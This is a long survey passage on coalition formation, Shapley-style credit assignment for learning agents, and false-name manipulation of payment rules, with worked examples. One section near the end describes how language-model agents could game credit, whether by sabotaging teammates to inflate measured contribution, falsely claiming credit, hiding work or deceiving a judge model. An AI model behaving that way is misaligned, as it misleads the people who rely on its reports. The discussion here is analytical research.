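The limit has moved little since that 2015 survey. In *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation*, Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2025) still put the limit of the fastest exact algorithm at 30 to 40 agents. SEFAR, a newer exact algorithm, splits coalitions of only some sizes, which is enough to reach every type of structure. In *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2026) measured its worst-case times at 1 second for 20 agents and 7.9 seconds for 22, about a third of what an earlier dynamic program needed. Each extra agent still roughly triples the time, so 30 agents could take about 14 hours in the worst case.

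With hundreds or thousands of agents, programs can't guarantee finding the best structure. SALDAE, the method in the 2025 paper, starts from some structure and repeatedly splits or merges coalitions, following the most promising results. Whenever it finds a new best structure, it checks the structures on a path between the old best and the new one. In tests with up to 20 agents, where the optimum was known, SALDAE found it in 91% of cases for one type of random values, compared with 7% and 5% for two other methods. For much larger groups, nobody can measure how far its answers are from the best.

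*Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) shows that when coalition values follow a simple random model, efficient methods very probably find a nearly optimal way to divide agents into coalitions. Real teams may not fit the model, since one rare combination of skills can be worth far more than the rest.

All of these programs also need the coalitions' values. For teams of AI agents, measuring those values may take far longer than finding the best coalition structure.

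### When agents choose for themselves

Agents with different owners may not accept the structure that a planner would choose. In a hedonic game, where each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition, there are several ways to define a stable structure:

- A structure is *Nash stable* if no agent would rather move to another existing coalition or work alone. The agents in the new coalition have no say.
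- It is *individually stable* if no agent would gain by moving to a coalition whose members would all accept it. They accept if none of them would be worse off.
- It is *core stable* if no group of agents would all be better off leaving to form a coalition of their own.

Suppose a platform requires equal shares and v(ABC) is 55. A and B get 30 each as a pair, but each agent gets 18.3 in the full group.

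| Structure | Nash stable? | Individually stable? | Core stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | Yes, because nobody gains by leaving alone | Yes | No, because A and B gain by leaving together |
| A and B together, C alone | No, because C would join them | Yes, because A and B would refuse C | Yes |

The right definition therefore depends on the platform's rules. If any agent can join any group, C can join uninvited and reduce the total from 60 to 55. If groups can refuse newcomers, and A and B can arrange to leave together, the better structure survives.

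If each coalition splits its earnings equally among its members, a core-stable structure always exists. The coalition with the highest earnings per member can form first, because none of its members could do better elsewhere. The remaining agents can then repeat the process.

Other preferences can make the agents cycle forever. Suppose A prefers B as a partner, B prefers C, and C prefers A. Each agent would rather work with either of the others than alone, but would rather work alone than with both. If A and B start together, B leaves for C, who was alone and so accepts. C then leaves for A, who is now alone, and A leaves for B, which returns the agents to where they started. None of the five structures is stable under any of the three definitions.

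A binding agreement would stop this cycle once the first pair formed, though one member of the pair would still prefer a different partner. Nash stability can fail even with two agents. If a weak coder wants to join a strong one who prefers to work alone, the strong coder will leave each time the weak one joins, and the weak one will follow again.

Checking a given coalition structure for Nash stability is easy, because a program only has to test whether any agent would prefer to join another coalition or be alone. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) ran this check in an experiment with six language-model agents.

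### Making offers in turn

When agents can also negotiate over money, the result depends on how they make offers. In 1993, Kalyan Chatterjee, Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray and Kunal Sengupta analyzed a procedure in which one agent proposes a coalition and a division of its earnings. The invited agents answer in turn. If they all accept, the coalition leaves for good and the others continue bargaining. The first agent to refuse makes the next proposal, but delay reduces everyone's eventual payment.

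This procedure can leave out an agent that would have increased the total. Suppose A and B can earn 60 together, v(ABC) is 75, so C adds 15, and each refusal reduces the value by 10%. A makes the first proposal.

- A can offer B 28.4 and keep 31.6. B accepts, because by refusing it could get 31.6 for itself one round later, which is worth 28.4 now.
- To include C as well, A would have to pay it 16.3. If C refused, it could offer A and B 28.4 each in the next round and keep 18.2, which is worth 16.3 now.

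Including C would add 15 but cost 16.3, so A leaves it out. The remaining pair earns 60, although all three could have earned 75 and the core is not empty. If C had made the first proposal, all three would have worked together.

With the original v(ABC) of 90, A would include everyone, offering B and C 28.9 each and keeping 32.1. Chatterjee and colleagues studied agents whose strategies do not depend on past offers. They found that when such agents lose little by waiting, the full group forms immediately, whoever proposes first, if and only if no smaller group earns more per member. With 75 to share, the full group earns 25 per member, less than the 30 each that A and B earn as a pair.

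The inefficiency depends on the rule that a coalition leaves for good. If A and B could admit C later, the three would have another 15 to share. A platform that lets groups renegotiate may avoid some of this waste, but that option also changes what agents demand at the start.

#### Offers from a mediator

An outside mediator can also propose mergers. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025), agents want to agree on a text, such as a community constitution. Each agent starts alone with its ideal version. The mediator picks two coalitions and uses a language model to suggest a compromise between their texts, giving more weight to the larger coalition. In the basic model, an agent accepts if the compromise is closer to its ideal than the current text is. The process stops when one coalition contains a majority.

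In Briman and colleagues' simulations, agents reached a text that a majority supported, even when some of their choices were random. The model assumes the mediator knows every agent's ideal text, which is optimistic if agents could gain by exaggerating their positions.

### When agents, abilities or commitments change

Airiau lists changing membership and uncertain abilities among the problems that multi-agent systems raise for the classical theory. For a central planner, departures are easier to handle than arrivals. The basic version of dynamic programming finds the best total for every possible group, so if agent A leaves agents B and C, the best total for the remaining two is already in its table. When an agent arrives, the program has to evaluate every group that includes the newcomer, which takes about twice as many calculations as it has already done.

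When abilities are uncertain, a planner can benefit from trying a structure that looks slightly worse. Suppose v(ABC) is equally likely to be 50 or 65. For a single job, A and B alone are the better choice, because they earn 60 and the full group averages 57.5. With ten jobs to do, the planner should try all three agents on the first one. The full group earns 2.5 less on that job on average, but half the time the planner learns that it can earn 5 more on each of the other nine jobs by using all three agents, an expected gain of 22.5.

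Agents can also belong to several coalitions at once. Rahwan and colleagues credit Shehory and Kraus with the first study of such *overlapping coalitions* among cooperative agents. Overlap can resolve a conflict that otherwise has no solution. In the earlier game with an empty core, where every pair can earn 90, the agents could adopt the half-time timetable that earns 135. Each could receive 45, and no pair could earn more by working together full time.

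So far, the agents' preferences have been known. In *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026), a program must infer them from a fixed record of past work. It then looks for a structure that is approximately Nash stable, meaning that no agent could gain much by moving.

The difficulty depends on what the record contains. If it shows how much each agent benefited, Cohen proves that a fairly small record is enough, as long as it covers the right combinations of agents. If it shows only how well each coalition did as a whole, the record must meet a stricter condition. For example, we can't tell from a total of 60 for A and B whether B was satisfied. Experiments in several settings supported the method, but a program that learns only from old records cannot try out a team that has never worked together.

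### Proposals for teams of language-model agents

Some recent proposals apply these ideas to language-model agents with different skills. They usually search for one good team for a task and leave the other agents idle, which is simpler than dividing all the agents into teams.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) proposes adding agents to a team one at a time. At each step, a program called a router looks for the agent that would add the most value to the team. It adds that agent if the extra value exceeds the cost of running it, and otherwise stops. Delays, errors and duplicated work reduce a team's value, so a larger team can be worth less than a smaller one.

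Eslami simulated this router with eight artificial agents. It averaged 99.5% of the best possible result and used about two agents per task, while using all eight reached only 38.8%. The router's result fell as low as 66% when the value estimates were noisy or when returns did not diminish, so that an agent could add more to a larger team than to a smaller one.

Diminishing returns are a questionable assumption for specialists who need each other. If A, B and C each cost 5 to run, the router stops before choosing anyone, because no agent earns anything alone, and it misses the 60 that A and B could earn together. If A is already on the team, the router correctly adds B, and leaves C out if v(ABC) is 55. A practical version might need to test pairs of agents first or always start with a planner.

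Eslami also proves guarantees for two related selection methods, but acknowledges that neither applies to the main router. The paper proves a limit on how far an agent's contribution to a particular team can differ from its Shapley value when returns diminish. It only sketches how to keep teams stable, give agents good incentives and change a team mid-task.

In *Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026), the agents belong to different organizations in a network. An organization that receives a task, along with a list of required skills, looks for partners among its direct neighbors, then among their neighbors, and so on. It considers only teams that have all the required skills and would earn enough to cover their costs, and picks the one that needs the least effort.

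Yang and Zhu simulated a medical network with 40 members and a task that required five skills, from reading intake forms to explaining the treatment to the patient. In one run, the search found a team of three within two steps of the starting point. The team's reward was 8.25 and its cost was 4.51, both in artificial units. Across many runs, teams were smaller on average when individual agents had more skills. The paper proves no theorems about the search.

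Yang and Zhu call their scheme incentive-compatible, but they assume only one task at a time, so an agent that refuses it earns nothing. Each member then has a reason to join as long as its payment covers its costs. With competing tasks, covering costs would not be enough, because a member might have a better offer elsewhere. They leave that case for future work.

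## How is credit shared among agents that learn together?

So far, the agents' abilities have been fixed. Suppose instead that A, B and C improve through *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries different actions and gradually favors those that bring a higher reward. The team receives a single reward, the 90 that its client pays, so each agent faces the *credit assignment* problem of learning from that reward what its own actions were worth.

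The simplest approach is to give every agent the whole team's reward. The agents then all have the same goal, but each has trouble telling how its own actions affect the reward. Suppose A and B would earn 80 without C on a good day and 40 on a bad one. C can add 30 by testing thoroughly or 20 by testing quickly. If C tests quickly on a good day and thoroughly on a bad one, it sees rewards of 100 and then 70, and may wrongly learn to test quickly. The problem gets worse as the team grows.

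### A learning signal doesn't have to be a fair share

A *difference reward* removes much of this noise by subtracting what the team would have earned without the agent. C then gets 30 for thorough tests and 20 for quick ones, on good and bad days alike. In symbols,

D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, c_i),

where G is the team's reward, z lists every agent's action, z₋ᵢ lists the actions of everyone except agent i, and c_i is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares this to the change in the team's reward if the agent "had never existed".

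In the original three-agent example, the difference rewards are 70, 50 and 30, the same amounts that failed as a division because they total 150 instead of 90. Learning signals, however, can add up to any amount, because an algorithm uses them only to determine which actions to make more likely.

The signal needs to rank each agent's actions correctly. Tumer and Wolpert point out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that the term subtracted from the team's reward to get an agent's difference reward does not depend on that agent's own action. An action that raises the team's reward by 10 therefore also raises the agent's difference reward by 10.

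One test of the idea used 100 faulty measuring devices. Each agent controlled one device, and the task was to choose devices whose errors cancel out. Agents that received the team's reward had trouble learning. The best signal was a variant that subtracts the average over the agent's possible actions instead of using a fixed default. With 1,000 devices, agents using this signal did up to twenty times better than a simple search.

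Shapley values always add up to the team's earnings, but they can rank actions wrongly. Suppose C can either improve its work with A and B, which raises v(ABC) from 90 to 100, or improve its work with A alone, which raises v(AC) from 40 to 70. All three agents will work together in either case, so only the first improvement raises the team's earnings. But it raises C's Shapley value by 10/3, or about 3.3, while the second raises it by 30/6, or 5. If C's reward were its Shapley value, C would learn to make the second improvement, even though it earns the team nothing extra.

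### Judging one agent at a time

Many actions bring rewards only later, so most methods also need to predict future rewards. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the team can expect if the agents take the joint action a in situation s. A neural network called a *critic* learns to estimate Q. The critic usually has access to all the agents' information during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on what it can observe.

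COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, compares an agent's action with what that agent does on average:

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′) Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′).

Here π_i(a′) is the probability that agent i chooses action a′, and the sum covers all its possible actions. The result, A_i, is the agent's *advantage*. If the critic expects 90 with thorough tests and 80 with quick ones, and C chooses each half the time, the average is 85. Thorough tests then get an advantage of 5 and quick tests −5. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that this method assumes teammates keep their current actions. Those actions may not be their best ones, so the team may never find the best joint plan.

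*Value decomposition* methods instead give each agent its own estimate, Q_i, and combine these into an estimate for the team. VDN, the earliest of the main methods, adds them up. QMIX, from 2018, combines them with a neural network, which allows more complicated relationships as long as the team's estimate never falls when an agent's estimate rises. If each agent then picks the action with its highest Q_i, the resulting joint action also has the highest team estimate.

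This condition excludes some simple tasks. Suppose A and B each choose between two file formats and earn 60 if their choices match, but nothing otherwise. The better format for A depends on B's choice, so A can't rank the two formats separately.

These methods are no longer the usual baselines for algorithms that adjust agents' policies directly. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with MAPPO and HAPPO. MAPPO (2022) adapts a popular single-agent algorithm that limits how much an agent's behavior can change in one update. HAPPO updates the agents one after another. Both give every agent the same advantage, so their success comes from stable learning rather than precise credit.

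### Giving credit to coalitions

The Shapley Q-value, from 2020, applies the Shapley formula to the critic's estimates:

φ_i(s, a) = Σ w(S) [Q(s, a_S∪{i}) − Q(s, a_S)],

where a_S is the joint action of the agents in S, and w(S) is the usual Shapley weight. According to Li and colleagues, the first version was difficult to combine with methods in which each agent learns its own Q. SHAQ, from 2022, solved this problem and was easier to use with larger teams.

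Ji and colleagues' method, CORA, uses the core instead. It first calculates the advantage A_S of every coalition S. This is the reward that the critic expects if the members of S repeat the actions they just tried while the others behave as usual, minus the reward it expects if everyone behaves as usual. CORA then divides the full team's advantage, A_N, among the agents so that

- Σ A_i = A_N over all the agents, and
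- Σ A_i ≥ A_S − ε over the members of each coalition S.

The method makes ε as small as possible, as in the least core, and adds a small penalty for very unequal credits. Agents can't leave the team during training, so the inequalities instead keep a promising set of actions from getting too little credit because of another agent's mistake.

Suppose agent B tries a new programming library and agent C tries a new testing tool. With Ji and colleagues' numbers, the library alone has an advantage of 5, the tool alone has −5, and the two together have −5.

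| Method | B's signal | C's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | −5 | −5 |
| COMA | 0 | −10 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| CORA | 2.5 | −7.5 |

The shared signal discourages B from using a library that usually helps, and COMA leaves B's behavior unchanged. The Shapley value and CORA encourage B to use the library again. They agree here but can differ elsewhere, even with two agents, because CORA makes credits more equal when its inequalities allow.

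To save time, CORA normally checks only about half of the coalitions, chosen at random. Ji and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, football and battles in the video game StarCraft. CORA did better than MAPPO and HAPPO on nearly every task, though HAPPO was slightly ahead on one of the robots. MAPPO and HAPPO both share one signal among all the agents, so the results support giving credit to coalitions but don't show whether the core does so better than the Shapley value.

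Li and colleagues used the nucleolus to help agents split into smaller groups for different parts of a task. One network estimates the most that each coalition could achieve, and another learns the agents' individual Q-values. Training is meant to reduce the largest shortfall between a coalition's potential and the sum of its members' Q-values. This corresponds to the first step in calculating the nucleolus, but omits the later steps, which reduce smaller shortfalls.

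In a StarCraft battle of eight soldiers against nine, the method won close to 80% of games, compared with about 50% for VDN, 40% for QMIX and 20% for SHAQ. In a game where eight predators chased four prey, it learned quickly, but QMIX did best in the end. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with MAPPO.

### Teams of language models

A team of language models may exchange dozens of messages before it gives an answer, and often the only feedback is whether that answer is right. Common training methods use this result as the reward for every agent. Assigning credit more precisely requires estimating how the team would have done without a given member, which recent projects do in different ways.

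#### Asking the agents

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prompts agents to discuss payments before they act, without training the models. After the job, each agent estimates what the team would have achieved without it, and the agents negotiate over the reward. The paper's formula uses Shapley weights but multiplies every weight by the agent's contribution to the full team. It would therefore give A, B and C 70, 50 and 30, and the agents have to negotiate such claims down to the amount available.

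Hua and colleagues compared the full procedure with agents that could not negotiate, agents that negotiated without any Shapley reasoning, and agents that only discussed payments in advance. In one game, an agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that another can escape and gain 10. Agents that could not negotiate consistently failed. The full procedure led to payoffs close to the Shapley value of 4.5 each.

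In another game, four heroes fought a monster, and each earned more points for attacking than for protecting the others. At the easiest level, the hero who did most of the protecting deserved 29.5% of the reward by the paper's measure. That hero received 25% when the agents only discussed payments in advance and 30% with the full procedure.

The results were less accurate in a simulated software company. When the agents built a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer agent received 25% of the reward, compared with 5% to 12% under a benchmark based on code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. The programmer agent also received 25%, compared with 31% to 47% under the benchmark.

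#### Hiding one agent's work

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), does train its agents. A planner divides a question into smaller tasks, and workers search the web or run code. The same language model plays every role, with different instructions. To estimate a worker's credit, SHARP hides its work, keeps everything else and checks whether the final answer is still right:

credit = R(full run) − R(run with the worker's part hidden),

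where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one case, the planner had to say what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. A worker found the correct figure, 92%, but when SHARP hid its report, the planner guessed 85%. The worker's credit was therefore 1.

SHARP, which stands for "Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy", credits each worker using only the last term of the Shapley formula, which is the worker's contribution to the full team. The planner's credit depends on the average positive credit of its workers. SHARP combines these credits with the team's result and a small reward for using tools correctly. It then compares each agent's reward across eight attempts at the same question.

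SHARP was trained on questions that require combining several facts and tested on four sets of research questions. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, it averaged 32.56 points out of 100. The paper reports relative gains of 23.66% over the average single-agent baseline and 14.05% over the average multi-agent baseline. The best single agent scored 27.89. The best rival team, MATPO, which gives every agent the same reward, scored 30.81, so SHARP led it by 1.75 points, or about 6%.

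SHARP had the highest score on all four test sets, but some leads were tiny, such as 37.29 to 37.10 on one set. On the set of questions most like its training data, it scored 50.76 to MATPO's 47.00. That set had only 200 questions, so chance could account for a gap of this size. Giving credit only to the planner raised the score from 47.00 to 47.60, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.00, so most of the improvement came from doing both.

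Estimating all the credits nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. After training, the team used about 9% less text to answer a question.

#### Tracing ideas through the conversation

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) estimate credit by having a language model trace each point-earning part of the final answer back through the messages it came from. This doesn't require hiding anything or running the team again. If a part needed the work of several agents, they share its points equally. Suppose one agent finds a fact, a second rewrites it, and a third writes the answer directly from the original. The first and third get half the points each, and the second gets nothing.

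Jiang and colleagues tested tracing on 50 medical questions, with three agents working on separate parts. Calculating exact Shapley values meant running and scoring all seven groups of agents, which took about 96 model calls per question. Tracing took about 14, or 85.7% fewer. They measured how closely each method's ranking of the agents matched the exact one, where 1 means identical rankings. Tracing scored 0.81, removing each agent in turn scored 0.58, and asking a model to judge the contributions directly scored 0.48.

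This was an easy test, because the agents did not depend on each other. Four other workflows were more complicated and had no exact values for comparison, so Jiang and colleagues inserted false statements into each agent's work and measured how far the team's score fell. These drops correlated well with the credits when the errors were moderate or serious (0.87), but less well when they were minor (0.61).

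Some agents with little credit could still ruin the result if their work was corrupted, so an operator should not use credit alone to decide which agents to monitor. Jiang and colleagues only measured contributions, so they did not show whether training on these credits would improve a team.

### Can agents get credit they don't deserve?

Removing an agent changes how the others behave. In the SHARP example, the planner answered from memory when it could not see the worker's report. If it had remembered the right figure, the worker would have received no credit for finding it. After training, only about 13% of the workers' contributions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and about 4% did the opposite. The other 83% made no difference to the result, though some may have been useful work that the rest of the team could replace.

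Suppose D, the second tester from the earlier examples, joins the team. Removing either tester alone then doesn't lower the team's value, so neither gets credit, even though removing both would lower it by 30. Jiang and colleagues found the same problem in their workflows. When two agents supplied the same essential information, removing them one at a time made both look unimportant.

The Shapley value avoids this problem by also considering teams without either tester, and gives each tester 7.5. But it then rewards duplication, because D gets 7.5 for work that C was already doing, while C's share falls from 20 to 7.5. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, argue that under the Shapley value, an agent gains almost nothing by copying a teammate's work and cannot gain by sabotaging it. Their paper is theoretical and tests neither claim, and this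 example contradicts the first.

Whether an agent can gain credit through sabotage depends on how the team estimates what would happen without that agent. Suppose C persuades A and B to use a file format that only C can read. The team now earns 80 instead of 90, but A and B would earn only 30 if C's work disappeared at the end. C's measured contribution rises from 90 − 60 = 30 to 80 − 30 = 50. This credit is misleading because C's action lowered the amount the formula subtracts.

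Yang and colleagues propose a safer estimate, which replays the conversation up to the missing agent's first message and lets the others continue from there. A and B would then never adopt the strange format and would earn 60 without C, so C's contribution would fall to 20. This protects against the trick, but generating new conversations takes more computation than hiding part of an old one.

The credits also depend on accurate grading. One SHARP question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist, and the planner answered accordingly. With the worker's report hidden, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper lists this worker as harmful, so training on cases like this would discourage accurate research.

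In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) predicts that rewarding agents for their apparent contributions will encourage free-riding and false claims of credit. Agents might also hide their work so that teammates can't take credit for it. For example, AI agents doing research might make their changes to shared code harder to understand if their teammates can see them. Adding another model to judge contributions might not help, because training would then reward agents for deceiving the judge.

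Anderson gives no observed case of agents learning to boast. The closest evidence comes from negotiations in Hua and colleagues' simulated software company. The programmer asked for up to 40% of the reward, arguing "Without me, no app exists", and the chief executive initially asked for 20% for approving the project but settled for 5%. However, these agents had been told to negotiate their shares and had not learned to boast through training. SHARP did train its agents, but its experiments measured accuracy and coordination, not whether agents described their work honestly.

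Judging agents' contributions from their messages is probably more vulnerable to false claims than measuring changes in the team's score. An agent can claim credit for a teammate's discovery, but the claim alone won't raise the score.

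## What happens when an agent can copy, split or merge its identity?

When a payment rule gives each player a share, one agent may gain by posing as several players, or several agents may gain by posing as one. They can do this on an open network, where a new name may be nearly free and nobody can see who is behind it.

An ordinary characteristic function can't show what an agent would gain by this, because it doesn't include what half an agent could earn. Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005), in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, therefore assigned values to sets of skills instead of sets of agents. In their model, an organizer knows which skills might exist and what each combination can earn, but not how many agents there are or who has which skill. The agents declare their skills, and the organizer decides what to pay them. An agent can't claim a skill it lacks, because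 the lie would come out once work began. But it can cheat in three ways:

- *False-name manipulation*: one agent divides its skills among several names.
- *Collusion under one name*: several agents pool their skills and pose as a single agent.
- *Skill hiding*: an agent declares only some of its skills.

### When more names pay, and when fewer do

Suppose a client pays 90 for a program that needs planning, coding and testing, and pays nothing for partial work. Agent A can plan, and agent B can code and test. Neither earns anything alone, so the Shapley value gives them 45 each. If B registers its testing skill under a second name, the game appears to have three essential players, and each gets 30. B collects two of these payments, so its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The nucleolus gives the same payments and has the same weakness.

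Agents can also gain by using fewer names. Suppose a job needs a planner and one coder, and the client accepts either Python or Java. One coder knows Python and another knows Java. As in the earlier game with one essential agent, the planner's Shapley share is 2/3 and each coder's is 1/6. If the coders pose as one agent that knows both languages, the planner has no other coder to work with, and the coders' joint share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Under the nucleolus, it rises from 0 to 1/2.

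The difference arises because the Shapley value splits each job equally among the names it needs, so an agent with two of those names gets two shares. It splits losses the same way, including the 30 deducted in the original example when all three agents work together. Two names out of three bear 20 of that loss, while one name out of two bears only 15. Any two of the agents would therefore gain 5 by posing as one. B and C, for instance, would get 55 instead of 50.

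### Why no fair rule stops false names

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no rule can meet all three of these conditions:

1. Agents that add the same amount to every group get the same payment.
2. The payments add up to everything the agents earn.
3. No agent gains by using false names.

The first example proves this. When A and B are the only players, each is essential, so the first two conditions require that each receive 45. When B uses two names, the same conditions require three payments of 30. B then receives 60, a gain of 15, which violates the third condition. The proof does not use the Shapley value, so it applies to every rule that meets the first two conditions.

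An agent may be able to divide its work even further, especially if it sells data. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give a formula for jobs that need all n players. If one player splits into k names that are all essential, its Shapley payment grows by a factor of

nk / (n + k − 1).

With two players and 90 to share, a player who splits gains 15 from a second name, 7.5 from a third and 4.5 from a fourth. A fee of 5 for each additional name would make that player stop at three names, and a fee above 15 would prevent the split. But the fee has to grow with the value of the job, and an honest newcomer may have to pay it too.

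### Paying for skills instead of names

The organizer can avoid the impossibility result by giving up the first condition and paying for each skill. It treats every declared skill as a player, calculates each skill's share, and pays each agent the total for its skills. B then gets 60 for coding and testing, whether it uses one name or two. This seems fair enough, since B does two of the three necessary tasks.

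However, paying for skills can reward an agent for hiding them. Suppose one coder knows both Python and Java. It gets 1/6 for each language, or 1/3 in total. If it hides Java, planning and Python are both essential and get 1/2 each, so the coder earns 1/2 instead of 1/3.

#### The anonymity-proof core

Yokoo and colleagues proposed the *anonymity-proof core* to prevent all three kinds of cheating. The organizer decides in advance how to divide the value among the skills in every set that agents might declare, and each division must be in the core. The organizer must also choose these divisions so that no agent ever gains by hiding a skill.

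In the two-language example, the only division in the core gives everything to planning, so a coder who knows both languages gets nothing. To keep that coder from hiding its knowledge of Java, the organizer must also give everything to planning when Python is the only language declared, even though the planner would then earn nothing without the coder.

Once there are four skills, there may be no set of divisions that fits together, even if every set of skills has a non-empty core. Yokoo and colleagues offer a weaker version that always exists, but some groups may have a reason to leave under it. The calculation also grows exponentially with the number of skills.

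#### The anonymity-proof Shapley value

Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, found a simpler rule. The organizer calculates the Shapley value of each skill once, as if every skill on its list were present. These numbers then serve as fixed weights. If T is the full list, S is the set of skills that agents declare and φ_s(T) is the weight of skill s, then s receives

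v(S) × φ_s(T) / Σ φ_t(T),

where the sum covers all the skills t in S.

Planning has a weight of 2/3 in the example, and each language has a weight of 1/6. A coder that declares both languages gets 1/3. If it hides Java, it gets (1/6) / (2/3 + 1/6) = 1/5, so hiding no longer benefits the coder. In general, hiding a skill can't raise the total to be divided or the agent's fraction of it.

This rule always exists and needs only one stored number per skill, but it satisfies some of Shapley's axioms only when every skill on the list is present. When only planning and Python are present, planning gets 4/5 and Python gets 1/5, even though both are essential. The payments also depend on which skills the organizer thinks might exist. If Java were not on the list, the Python coder would get 1/2 instead of 1/5, even if nobody knew Java in either case.

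Ohta and colleagues proved that some such compromise is unavoidable. Suppose a job needs either skills 1 and 2 or skills 3 and 4. If agents declare only skills 1, 2 and 4, skill 4 adds nothing, so under the null-player axiom all the earnings should go to skills 1 and 2. An agent with skills 1, 2 and 3 could therefore get all the earnings by hiding skill 3. To remove that incentive, it must also get all the earnings when all four skills are declared, which leaves nothing for skill 4. The same argument applies to each of the other skills, so none of the four could be paid, although the job earns money.

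In simulations with 3 to 12 skills and random values, the new rule assigned about a tenth of the money differently from the ordinary Shapley value. It also does not guarantee stability, because when every skill is present it equals the ordinary Shapley value, which can lie outside the core.

### Splitting votes

In a weighted voting game, an agent can divide its votes among several names. In the imaginary parliament of 101 members, the Moderates have 22 seats and a third of the power. If they split into parties with 13 and 9 seats, their combined share of the power falls to 30%. The Conservatives can now form a majority with the larger Moderate party and the Greens, who previously had no power.

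Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, worked out how much a split into two names can matter when there are n players. It can raise a player's Shapley value by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2, or lower it by a factor of at most (n + 1)/2. Three players with two votes each can reach both limits:

- If a decision needs all six votes, a player that splits into two single votes raises its share from 1/3 to 1/2, because both names are essential.
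- If it needs five votes, the same split lowers the share from 1/3 to 1/6, because either name can replace the other.

*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that however a large player splits its votes, and among however many names, their combined Shapley value can't exceed twice the player's share of the votes. Finding a profitable split is NP-hard in general, but feasible when the weights are modest and the player uses only a few names.

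### When the copy can do the work

In these examples, a second name adds no ability, but the owner of a software agent can make a copy that does the same work. Yokoo and colleagues left the case of duplicate skills to later research, although their example with two interchangeable coders already shows what two copies would do.

Suppose A and B can earn 60 together, and B's owner enters k copies of B as separate players. A adds 60 unless it joins first, which happens in a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the possible joining orders. A's Shapley share is therefore k/(k + 1) of the 60, and the copies share the rest.

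| Copies of B | A's Shapley value | All the copies together | A's payment in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | Anything from 0 to 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Copies that compete weaken their own side, and with only two of them, the core gives A everything. If the copies act as one player, A has no alternative and their joint share returns to 30. A common owner could make them cooperate, but copies with separate goals may undercut one another.

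Copying is more attractive when there is work for the copy. Suppose two planners can each earn 60 by working with a coder, B. A single B gets 40 because the planners compete for it. With two copies of B, both planners can work, so the total doubles to 120 and B's owner gets 60.

#### Copies that add nothing but still get paid

Copying can also increase an agent's payoff when the copy adds no value, provided that the original is valuable alone. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers who each get half the revenue. If one of them sells the same data again under another name, its share rises to 2/3, although the buyer gains nothing from the copy.

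In any order of joining, only the first of the seller's copies adds value. With more copies, the first tends to arrive earlier, so the seller's total payment moves towards what it would earn if it always came first. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that this total approaches v({i}), the amount the agent could earn alone. That amount is the full price for a seller whose data is enough by itself, but zero for B, who needs a planner. The paper also proves that an extra copy never lowers the total when returns diminish.

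*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes an experiment in which two parties pooled data to train a program that recognizes digits. One party entered up to four extra copies of its dataset. When payments were Shapley values based on the program's accuracy, that party's total payment rose with each copy and the honest party's fell.

### Payment rules that don't reward copies

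One remedy is to use the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight. If an agent makes c useless copies, each of its c + 1 names adds value only to coalitions that contain none of its other names. The agent's total payment is therefore multiplied by (c + 1)/2^c. One copy leaves the payment unchanged, two reduce it to three quarters, and three reduce it to half.

But the Banzhaf value doesn't always pay out exactly what the group earns. Suppose two sellers have interchangeable data worth 90, and each gets 45. If one makes a copy of itself, each of the three identities gets 22.5. The copier still gets 45 in total, the honest seller loses half its income, and 22.5 is left undistributed. If the market scales up the payments to distribute the full 90, the copier gets 60, so copying becomes profitable. Han and colleagues also adapted the Shapley value to resist copying by giving less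 weight to small coalitions, but their version may leave money undistributed too.

The honest seller's loss matters because a competitor might copy its data out of spite. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) addresses this problem for markets that combine data to make forecasts. When the market values a group of data sources with others missing, the paper's method treats the missing data as if someone had set it independently, instead of inferring it from related data. The paper demonstrates the method on wind-power forecasts.

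Burnat and Davidson instead try to detect copies before calculating payments. Their method groups similar pieces of data, treats each group as one player, and prevents repeated items from increasing the group's value. In tests on artificial data, sellers who submitted copies or near-copies received 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times under the new method.

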